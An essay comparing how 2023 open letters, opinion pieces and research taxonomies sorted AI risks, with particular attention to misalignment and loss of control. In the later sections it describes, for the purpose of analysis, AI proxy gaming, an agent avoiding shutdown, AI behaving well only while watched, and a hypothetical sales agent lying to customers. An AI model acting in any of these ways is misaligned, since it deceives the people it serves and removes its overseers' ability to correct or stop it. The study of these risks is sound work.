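# How 2023 commentary sorted AI risks, and what its taxonomies left out

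## The AI risk debate of 2023 and the terms it used

A risk taxonomy sorts the possible harms of artificial intelligence (AI) into named categories. Researchers had drawn up such lists for years, and the practice spread in 2023 as scientists and company heads signed open letters, think tanks issued reports, and governments published their own lists. The authors disagreed about which risks to include. Some gave a separate heading to the possibility that people lose the ability to direct or stop an AI system. Others mentioned it in passing, or wrote only about fraud, bias and lost jobs.

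The American company OpenAI set off the rush on 30 November 2022, when it released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next). It released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more capable than GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May, and on 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Seven companies gave the White House voluntary safety commitments in July. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the G7 group of rich democracies issued a code of conduct for developers.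 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In December European Union negotiators agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI Act.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. Two annotators read 400 sentences about danger, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Concrete worries such as fraud explain much of the rise. But the share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to nearly three in ten, and readers could not easily tell whether these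 sentences referred to scams or the end of humanity.

### Six terms

Specialists used a narrower vocabulary, though not all in the same way. The UK government's October 2023 *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* is a useful guide to much of it. In the paper, "frontier AI" means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day.

*Misuse* means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. For example, a criminal might use AI to imitate the voice of someone's colleague and trick them into revealing a password. The UK government reported that criminals were already doing this.

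*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. For example, a recommendation algorithm built to hold viewers' attention might learn that extremist videos do this well and promote them, though its makers never asked for that. The term does not imply that the system is malicious or conscious.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The UK government described two routes to it. In the first, people hand over more and more decisions because the systems are cheaper or better, until an economy depends on them so heavily that taking the decisions back would be too disruptive. In the second, a system acts to increase its influence and reduce human control, which requires both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures.

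Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other, though many writers in 2023 treated them as synonyms. A company that runs a misaligned recommendation algorithm can still switch it off. People might also lose control of a powerful system that was doing exactly what its user had asked, for example if a terrorist gave it the goal of preserving itself. Experts disagreed sharply about how likely any of this was. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), participants in a discussion of the subject thought the systems of the time were fairly easy to control, because they needed human prompting and generally failed at planning over time.

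The British government uses the label *societal harms* for a mixed group of risks that includes misinformation, disruption of the labour market and bias. An example of bias is a hiring program that marks down applicants from one ethnic group because it learned from records that reflect past discrimination. The category overlaps with others. False information counts as a societal harm when a chatbot produces it by mistake, but as misuse when a propagandist orders it. Bias could also be classed as misalignment, since the government itself remarked that discrimination by a model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", in which the system behaves in a way its developers did not intend. On that reading, the distance between "present harms" and "alignment", which people on both sides of the 2023 debate took for granted, depends partly on how risks are classified.

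*Structural risk* is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and power, with no single bad actor or faulty system behind it. The standard example is nuclear deterrence. A state feels safe from a first strike as long as some of its missiles and submarines would survive to hit back. If AI could find these weapons by sifting surveillance data, the state would have a reason to fire early in a crisis, even if its leaders were not reckless and no computer had malfunctioned.

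An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. One example would be a pathogen that terrorists design with AI's help and that kills everyone. Unlike the other five terms, it describes the size of a disaster but not its cause. The pathogen is a case of misuse, but a permanent loss of control to a misaligned system would be equally existential.

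### Sortings already in circulation

The 2023 lists of AI risks built on earlier categories. By 2019 analysts commonly divided the risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, defined accidents as harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, with a self-driving car that misreads the road as the typical case. They argued that the two categories were not enough, because both focus attention on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the tool or the machine that failed. That focus suggests narrow remedies, such as ethical guidelines, punishment for culprits and more careful engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which they illustrated with the First World War. On one reading of its origins, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise all at once or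 not at all, which helped to bring on the war even though the railways worked as intended.

The best example given of structural risk is a death in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving vehicles killed a person. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing the unit. Better engineering alone would not have removed that pressure. The death is also hard to classify, since its last step was an accident and its earlier causes were structural. It is therefore more useful to ask how each of the three labels applies to an event than to assign the event to only one.

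Writers also meant different things by the same labels. Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted any unethical use of AI as misuse, with malice as the clearest case. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post co-written by the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, counts only malicious uses, which would exclude an employer who monitors staff too closely but believes it is good management. The term "accident" was more contentious. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), one side argued that a disaster caused by negligence is neither accident nor misuse, and that calling it an accident excuses the developers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

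Researchers at the AI company DeepMind took another approach and sorted by the kind of harm. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas:

1. discrimination, exclusion and toxicity;
2. information hazards, such as leaks of private data;
3. misinformation;
4. malicious uses;
5. harms from human-computer interaction, such as trusting a chatbot too much because it seems human;
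6. automation, access and environmental harms.

The list is careful and broad, but it omits loss of control. The authors deliberately excluded risks that they expected to depend on capabilities several years away, and risks that require superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They pointed readers to other literature for those. They also called their work a snapshot, begun in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021.

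The same group revised the scheme a year later in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022). The revised taxonomy kept six areas under slightly different names and marked each risk as "observed" if researchers had already documented it in language models, or "anticipated" if they had not but thought it likely enough to deserve attention. It listed all the discrimination risks as observed, but three of the four malicious uses, including help with code for cyberattacks, as still anticipated. By October 2023 the UK government could cite claims by hacking forum users that ChatGPT had helped them rewrite malware. The revised taxonomy again left superintelligence and the safety of AI with general human-level abilities to other work.

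An older split between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns lay behind that division of labour. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) described tension between two camps of researchers. The near-term camp worked on privacy, algorithmic bias and accidents with self-driving cars, and tended to regard talk of superintelligence as a distraction. Some in the long-term camp answered that their problems dwarfed all the others. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two labels conflated at least four separate choices: whether to study present or much more advanced systems, immediate or distant effects, well-understood or speculative problems, and harms of every size or only the largest.

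The confusion led to misdirected arguments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was the best-known proponent of the view that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut him by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. The division into two camps also left out whole subjects. Today's algorithms might entrench inequalities for generations, or permanently change what people expect of privacy. These are long-term effects of near-term technology, so they don't clearly fit either category.

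### How the cut decides the contents

An author can classify the harms of AI by cause, by type of harm, by time or by who is responsible for dealing with them. The Uber crash falls into a different category under each scheme. Sorted by cause, it is an accident or a product of competition. Sorted by type of harm, it is a death on the road, a category that leaves out the switched-off brake. Sorted by time, it is a near-term harm, grouped with biased hiring software and separated from the case it most resembles, in which a developer of much more powerful AI skips a safety test because a rival is about to launch. An author sorting by responsibility would have to choose between the engineers, the company and the road-safety regulator.

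Officials particularly like this last division because it identifies which risks are theirs to handle. The *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the British meeting to misuse and loss of control, and noted that other bodies, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, were working on other harms. It added that this was not meant to minimise those harms. Yet that same month, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described the summit's subject as misuse, loss of control and societal harms. The two documents therefore differed on whether bias counted as a risk of frontier AI.

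*The AI Risk Repository* provides direct evidence of what a taxonomy can leave out. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and looked for an existing taxonomy that could hold them all, starting with DeepMind's from 2022, one of the most cited and most comprehensive. The risks that most often failed to fit concerned the safety and failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on those systems, and competition between developers or failures of governance. DeepMind's taxonomy had no category for misalignment. The team had to add a seventh domain for safety, and its first draft of that domain began with AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones.

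Sorting risks by cause instead does not remove the problem. Slattery and colleagues built a second scheme that classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was caused on purpose, and whether it was caused before or after the system's release. Misalignment fits easily into this scheme, but structural risk does not, because a harm with no human or machine culprit falls most naturally into the residual class "Other".

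### Four questions

The 2023 lists divide AI risks in different ways, so searching them only for the word "misalignment" would reveal little. Four questions allow a fairer comparison.

1. Is misalignment or loss of control named, in those words or in plain equivalents?
2. Does it have a category of its own, or is it an example under some other heading?
3. Is a mechanism given, that is, some account of how the harm would come about?
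4. Is any measure attached to it, such as a test, a legal duty or a research programme?

A list can do well on the first question and badly on the others, which are harder to satisfy. A drafting committee can easily add a phrase about control, but describing a mechanism means making a claim that others can dispute, and proposing a measure usually commits somebody to spending money.

The precursors show how the questions work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe came closest to describing misalignment when they wrote of an AI system "behaving in unintended ways", which they put in the same accident category as car crashes. They gave a general mechanism, the difficulty of foreseeing how complex and opaque learning systems will fail, and named research on making systems more interpretable and robust as the usual response. The DeepMind taxonomy of 2021 has no category for loss of control, and so gives no mechanism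 for it or measure against it. By contrast, it gives discriminatory language its own heading, traces it to the text that models learn from, and proposes selecting that text better.

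## Open letters and opinion articles

The best-known open letters and opinion articles of 2023 became prominent because of who signed them or which outlet printed them, and most of their authors worked in the United States or Britain. They show how influential people reasoned, but they aren't a representative sample of that year's writing about AI, so we can't use them to judge how common each view was. The authors were also answering one another, often within days, so it helps to read the pieces roughly in order of date.

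### The pause letter and its critics

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, went on to collect more than 31,000 signatures. In it the institute asked whether humanity should:

1. let machines fill its channels of information with propaganda and falsehood;
2. automate every job, including the satisfying ones;
3. develop nonhuman minds that might come to outnumber, outwit and replace people;
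4. risk losing control of civilisation.

The first two questions concern what the British government later called societal harms. The last two concern AI systems as rivals to people, and one of them is specifically about loss of control. The institute linked all four to competition between laboratories. It said they were racing to build systems that not even their makers could "understand, predict, or reliably control", which left decisions that affected everyone to "unelected tech leaders".

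The remedies cover all four questions. Watermarks would help people tell synthetic material from real, and well-funded institutions would cope with economic disruption. For the other two dangers, the institute wanted public money for technical safety research, official tracking of large pools of computing power, and the six-month pause. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce.

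A footnote cites twelve works to support the claim that advanced AI poses "profound risks to society and humanity". The institute cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a paper by Joseph Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. But it also cited DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy, whose authors had deliberately left out superintelligence, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of ever-larger language models.

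Those four did not want the letter to cite them, and they issued a formal response on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Mitchell, who had earlier overseen ethical AI research at Google, explained their main complaint in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said the institute had taken "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and that its story about AI served its own supporters. She called ignoring harms already under way "a privilege that some of us don't have". On this view, present harms come first because particular people are suffering them now.

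The remark about supporters referred to money as well as ideas. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left it in 2018, signed the letter. His foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, which made it the largest listed donor. These ties are a reason to read the letter warily, but they have no bearing on whether people could lose control of AI. Mitchell's other, more practical objection was that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute referred instead to models larger than GPT-4, but this hardly helped because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size.

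Two days before the joint response, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who had spent twenty years trying to interest the industry in the dangers of AI, had attacked the letter from the opposite side. He thought a pause was better than nothing but refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. His article in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, covers one category of risk, the death of everyone on Earth, and gives an argument for how this would happen.

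Yudkowsky argued that developers cannot interpret the huge arrays of numbers that make up a modern AI model. They might in principle create a system that cares about people, but nobody knows how. A system built without that knowledge would therefore most likely do something other than what its makers want, and have no concern for human life. It could kill people without hating them, because they are made of matter it could put to other uses. If it were also far more intelligent than its makers, they would have about as much chance against it as a ten-year-old playing chess against a leading chess program. Keeping it inside a computer would not help for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email to them. He added that any system that searches powerfully enough for ways to bring about a complicated outcome would be dangerous, whether or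 not it is conscious.

Yudkowsky put the risk of superhuman AI killing everyone above all others because nobody would survive a failed first attempt to learn from it. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long, so a six-month pause was too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, a cap on computing power that would be lowered over time, and a record of every specialised chip sold. He also argued that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, even at some risk of nuclear war.

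That last proposal drew most of the attention. In an addendum two days later, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not suggested using nuclear weapons. He meant that countries in the agreement should not let a nuclear power's threats of retaliation deter them from a conventional strike. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to take up the plan.

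The weakest step in Yudkowsky's argument is the move from the claim that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, which may be true, to the conclusion that an AI most likely won't care. Developers often get useful results from methods they understand poorly, and a system trained on human writing might pick up some rough version of human concerns. Yudkowsky did not say what aims training would produce instead, or offer evidence from existing models. The later steps, from an indifferent and much more intelligent system to disaster, are much better supported.

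### One sentence on extinction

In April, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups and co-author of the annual *State of AI Report*, joined the call to slow down. He wrote an essay in the Financial Times about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level abilities in all areas. According to a summary by Longreads (2023), Hogarth warned that "God-like AI" might escape human control and understanding and make humanity obsolete or destroy it. He urged companies to cooperate, accept some government oversight and spend more on alignment research. Like Yudkowsky's article, the essay is mainly about loss of control, but Hogarth assumes that the companies can still solve the problem if they stop competing.

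In May Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, began to warn in public about the dangers of large language models and AGI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, criticized such warnings as "sci-fi" that was "dressed up as science", and noted that experts had been warning for many years about risks that were "real and here now". They put present harms first, which fits the evidence, because researchers had documented those harms while the others were still conjecture.

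The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence statement two weeks later, on 30 May. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of comparable scale. The signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

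The sentence names extinction as an outcome but gives no cause, such as misalignment or loss of control, and no measure against it. It was deliberately brief. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. The brevity also allowed people who feared misuse to sign alongside people who feared a machine with its own aims.

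The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had both kinds of danger in mind. Bova reports in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that Hendrycks, in an email to CBS MoneyWatch, described "numerous pathways" to disaster, including a form of misuse in which people use AI to make bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the signatures as support for the view that misalignment threatens humanity, though commentators on both sides often did.

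Hendrycks singled out extinction because he wanted governments to set up institutions for AI before they needed them, and he argued that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19. He named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that also required attention.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply on the website fast.ai, argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that climate change, which the statement leaves out, had very probably already begun. If the signatories believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, it argued, the company heads among them should close their data centres at once and hand everything to governments. If they did not believe this, the comparison with the war then under way in Ukraine looked strained.

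The dilemma is harder for the executives than for the professors, who did not run data centres that they could close. But even an executive could take a middle position, which was roughly Hendrycks's view, that the danger is years away and the necessary institutions will also take years to build. An executive could add that one company's withdrawal would achieve little because its rivals would carry on. Yudkowsky had heard that excuse from many researchers and thought it was a good reason for the rest of humanity to step in.

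### Andreessen's five risks

Marc Andreessen, a billionaire technology investor, said he wrote his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington, in an interview covered by Shin (2023) in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. The essay, published in June by his firm a16z, has the most orderly risk taxonomy among the opinion pieces, although Andreessen presented it mainly to rebut it. He listed the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, produce crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things, and accepted only the last of the five.

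He answers that the first fear rests on a category error. Animals want things because evolution shaped them to compete for survival, whereas AI is "math – code – computers", which people build and own, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. This is a fair reply to films about robots that wake up and turn on their makers. It does not answer the argument Yudkowsky had published in March, which does not depend on AI being alive or having a will to survive. Software can do harm without being alive, as when a recommendation algorithm promotes extremist videos.

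Andreessen had a better point when he asked for a testable hypothesis, what observation would show that the fear is mistaken, and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. Yudkowsky had conceded that the critical thresholds might not be obvious and that a laboratory could cross them without noticing. Such an argument is difficult to refute, and equally difficult to use in deciding when a ban should start or end.

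On the second fear, that AI will ruin society, Andreessen discussed hate speech and misinformation, and he used the word "alignment" in an unusual way. He claimed that people afraid of extinction had used the term "AI safety", and that people worried about harmful content now used "AI alignment". He argued that alignment with human values always means alignment with the values of particular people. He also argued that rules against plainly terrible content tend to expand, as he believed they had on social media, until governments and activists use them against opinions they dislike. This mattered to him because he expected AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world". His concern about who sets the values is serious. But most specialists used "alignment" for the problem of getting a system to pursue any intended aim at all, so someone who searched 2023 commentary for the word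 would wrongly count these pages as a discussion of misalignment.

Andreessen's case against mass unemployment is textbook economics. He argued that machines raise output per worker, prices fall, and customers spend what they save on other things, which creates new industries and jobs. Wages rise too, because employers compete for workers who have become more productive. In his view, people who fear mass unemployment wrongly assume that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. He applied the same reasoning to the extreme case in which machines replace all existing labour, arguing that prices would fall almost to zero and demand for new products would rise enormously. But the new products might need no human workers either, and a person without wages may be unable to buy even cheap goods.

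a16z was still making the argument three years later. Fortune (2026) reported it alongside a Stanford finding that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% in relative terms since ChatGPT's release. The firm replied that entry-level jobs had grown where AI assists workers instead of replacing them. The economist Anton Korinek rejected the historical comparison altogether, arguing that a successful AGI would be nothing like another Industrial Revolution.

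Andreessen dealt with inequality more briefly. He argued that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everyone, so the benefits spread, and he pointed out that leading chatbots were already free to use. On misuse, he argued that nearly every bad thing a person might do with AI is already a crime, and that the police and the armed forces can use AI for defence. He thought restricting the technology itself would be futile because code is far easier to obtain than plutonium.

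Outside his numbered list, Andreessen added that "the single greatest risk" of AI was that China would achieve global dominance in it. His remedy was for American companies to build as fast as possible. Because he saw losing the AI race as the danger, while the pause letter describes the race itself as a cause of danger, neither side could accept the other's remedy without giving up its own account of the problem.

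### Present risks first

At the end of June, the scientific journal Nature published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and wanted discussion of "actual risks" and action to contain them. Part of their argument was that talk of doomsday might crowd out work on existing harms.

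Price and Connelly (2023), a philosopher and a historian, objected to this in *Nature and the Machines*. One is a former director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the other is its current director. They argued that people can worry about two things at once, and that the editors had ignored the consequences of being wrong. A hospital emergency room tests many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one patient with a failing heart is much worse than wasting a blood test. By the same reasoning, the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

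Price and Connelly illustrated the point with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials were appalled at the prospect of a delay, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. Management had put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers at NASA thought it was closer to 1 in 100. For AI, Price and Connelly proposed commercial aviation as a crude standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in ten million per flight. Nature's editors could not have shown that the risk of extinction from AI was lower than that.

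This shifts the burden of proof, and it answers Andreessen as well as Nature. But if a large enough disaster deserves attention on almost no evidence, anyone who can imagine one can claim attention. Price and Connelly's safeguard is that decision-makers should listen when the warning comes from leading scientists in the field. They conceded that the AI case was less clear than the shuttle's, where the engineers had designed the part that failed, and that not all leading AI scientists agreed. Their argument therefore shows that the editors were wrong to dismiss the risk, but not how much money or attention it deserves compared with the other risks. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argued in August for discussing both.

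Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, drew up his own list in July, in a blog post titled *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. Henshall (2023), in *Why Bill Gates Isn't Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, reported five risks:

1. misinformation and deepfakes, meaning fake but realistic video or audio, which could help fraudsters or sway elections;
2. cyberattacks, because AI could automate the search for weaknesses in software;
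3. the loss of jobs;
4. bias and invented facts;
5. pupils who never learn to write because a chatbot does it for them.

Gates was calm mainly because people had managed earlier risks. They learned to distrust emails from supposed Nigerian princes, states have negotiated limits on arms, and earlier machines created jobs as well as destroying them. AI could also help with some of the problems, for instance by detecting deepfakes or finding software flaws before criminals do. The analogies work best for risks that arrive gradually enough for people to adapt. Henshall noted that Gates still owned a stake in Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and that he had left out the low pay of outsourced workers in Kenya and the lawsuits over copyright. Both were present-day problems, so a list of present risks can be selective too.

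Gates left misalignment off his July list, though he had discussed it in March. In a passage quoted in *[Linkpost] GatesNotes*, he wrote that a machine might decide its interests differed from ours or "simply stop caring about us". He thought the problem was "no more urgent" than before the recent breakthroughs, because they had not brought truly general AI much closer. In May he signed the statement on extinction. In July he limited himself to risks that were "already present, or soon will be", which excluded misalignment by definition. A researcher could therefore class Gates as ignoring loss of control or as alarmed by it, depending on whether they counted only the July post or only the May signature, even if his opinion never changed.

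His view of the other risks changed later. In August 2026 he published an essay that again listed jobs and crime, but Fortune (2026) quoted him as writing that "many jobs will disappear forever". He no longer relied on the economy alone to make up for the losses, and proposed reserving some work for humans and taxing robots. He had first raised the idea of a robot tax nine years before, according to GeekWire.

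### Sorting the speakers instead of the risks

In September, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders published *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) in the New York Times. They classified the people who warned about AI by the words they used and the interests they served. *Doomsayers* speak of safety and fear extinction. *Reformers* speak of ethics and oppose harms such as racist policing software and hiring tools that rate women lower. *Warriors* speak of national security and warn about terrorists or losing to China.

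Schneier and Sanders sided with the reformers, but for a different reason than Nature. They saw the fear of uncontrollable AI as a displaced fear of uncontrolled companies. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had called the machine that turns the whole world into paper clips a caricature of a start-up's business plan. If they are right, society already knows the remedy, which is to limit corporate power. Schneier and Sanders called for more transparency, legal liability and a publicly run AI project to compete with the private ones.

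Sorting by faction makes it easier to notice who gains from a proposal. Strict rules against misuse, for example, would cost a start-up more than they would cost OpenAI. But it also attaches each risk to a type of person, and many people don't fit. Sam Altman appears among the warriors, though he had signed the statement on extinction in May. The pause letter raised questions about propaganda and jobs as well as nonhuman minds. A person's motive, even a bad one, also doesn't settle whether their warning is true. Schneier and Sanders acknowledged that doomsayers and reformers both want AI to align with human interests.

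### Who explained how misalignment would arise

The table applies the four questions from the previous section to each text. A dash means that the author offered nothing on the point.

| Text | Misalignment or loss of control | Place in the list | Mechanism | Measure against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March | Named | Own question, last of four | Racing companies build systems they don't understand | Pause, audits, safety research, tracking of computing power |
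| Yudkowsky in TIME, March | Named | The only risk | Full chain of steps | Worldwide ban on large training runs |
| Mitchell in Reuters, March | – | – | – | – |
| Hogarth, as summarised by Longreads, April | Named | Main subject | Race to AGI | Alignment research, cooperation, oversight |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May | Only extinction | The only risk | – | – |
| Andreessen for a16z, June | Named as "kill us all" | First of five, rejected | Describes a version in order to rebut it | – |
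| Nature editorial, June | Only "existential risks" | Dismissed | – | – |
| Gates's post, July | – | – | – | – |
| Schneier and Sanders, September | Named | One faction's concern | A passing phrase | Only general limits on companies |

Only Yudkowsky set out the causes step by step. The pause letter and Hogarth's essay add an earlier cause, competition, which is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. Competition explains why a company might release a system before understanding it, but not why the system would have aims of its own, since a careless company could just as easily release one that is biased or leaks private data. Readers of the pause letter had to follow its footnote to Carlsmith and others for that explanation.

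Schneier and Sanders's passing phrase describes a different mechanism from Yudkowsky's. Their paper-clip machine consumes the Earth in "single-minded pursuit of their programmed goal". Its makers succeeded in giving it the goal they chose, but they chose a foolish one. Yudkowsky worried that developers cannot reliably give a system whatever goal they choose. Few readers of the opinion pages in 2023 would have learned of this difference, which matters because choosing the goal more carefully would address only the first problem.

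The authors also disagreed about whether people would get a warning, and much of how they ranked the risks depends on the answer. Schneier and Sanders cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected that existential dangers would not be sudden and that there would be time to change course. If Brooks is right, Gates and Nature's editors could put present harms first with little risk and revise their lists when the evidence changed, but if Yudkowsky is right, the decisive evidence would arrive with the disaster. Neither side offered a way to tell in advance which was right, so Andreessen's question about how anyone would recognise the danger zone went unanswered.

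## Risk lists from researchers and think tanks

Letters and opinion articles rarely explained how an AI system would come to have aims of its own. Researchers who drew up taxonomies in 2023 had more room to do so. Four of their papers, published between May and October, are worth comparing because each sorts risks differently: by the source of the danger, the properties of the model, the people accountable, or the kind of harm. The four don't represent the whole field, since two came from Google DeepMind and two from Californian research centres where people already worried about catastrophe.

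Two American policy reports from the same spring, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the AI Now Institute, provide a contrast because they start from law and corporate power. Both groups campaign for tighter control of technology companies, so their reports do not represent think tanks in general.

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A company trains an AI agent to sell subscriptions and scores it by the number of sales. Although nobody at the company asked it to lie, the agent learns that customers buy more often when it falsely tells them a discount ends at midnight.

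### Four sources of catastrophe

The Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction named no causes. Its director supplied some within weeks. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, wrote for a wide audience and divided the danger into four sources:

1. *Malicious use*, an intentional cause. People use AI to make bioweapons, spread propaganda or watch a whole population, or they deliberately release agents that nobody controls.
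2. *AI race*, a structural cause. Competition pushes armies and companies to deploy unsafe systems or to hand decisions over to them.
3. *Organisational risks*, an accidental cause. A developer with a weak safety culture leaks a dangerous model or overlooks a fault.
4. *Rogue AIs*, an internal cause. A system pursues goals that conflict with people's interests.

Many dangerous technologies involve the first three, but the authors regarded the fourth as unique to AI. They described four ways it could come about, starting with *proxy gaming*. Developers often cannot measure exactly what they want, so they reward something measurable that usually goes with it. OpenAI researchers did this when they trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that also gave points for hitting targets. The AI found a spot where it could hit three targets over and over. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and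 never finished the race, but scored more than it would have by racing properly.

The second is *goal drift*, in which a system that keeps learning acquires new goals. People who first want money for what it buys can similarly come to want it for itself. The third is *power-seeking*. An agent sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once switched off, so even a trivial goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. The fourth is *deception*. An AI system might behave well while its developers are watching and pursue other goals later, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to reduce emissions only under laboratory test conditions.

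The sales agent is a clear case of proxy gaming. The company wanted honest sales but rewarded sales of any kind, so the agent lied to make them. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore class the lie as a small example of misalignment. The lie is much milder than the deception that worried them most, because the agent misleads customers but hides nothing from its developers.

They argued that small cases like this could grow into catastrophes, since a more intelligent system finds more loopholes and a more powerful one can do more damage through them. This was a forecast based on real but small cases. They called these mechanisms more speculative than the other three sources and described their premises about power-seeking as "plausible but not certain".

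Loss of control also appears outside the fourth heading, rogue AIs. Hendrycks and colleagues discussed the gradual handover of decisions to machines under the AI race heading, and they thought failing to stop such races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. The race could affect the sales agent too. An AI that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so competition may favour the second kind. If honest agents sell less, a company that corrects a dishonest agent may lose customers to rivals that don't.

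### A tree of accountability

Also in June, two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, borrowed a method from safety engineers, who trace every way a machine could fail by drawing a tree of yes-or-no questions. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, started their tree from the condition that AI has caused harm on the scale of a whole society. Five questions then lead to six types of risk:

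1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference.
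5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

One shop's dishonest agent would not meet the starting condition. But suppose its maker licenses it to thousands of shops and millions of people overpay. One company is accountable, and it expected a large impact. If it did not foresee the lying, the harm is Type 3. If complaints then reach the managers and they leave the agent running because it makes money, the harm becomes Type 4, or company negligence in ordinary language, even though the agent itself has not changed.

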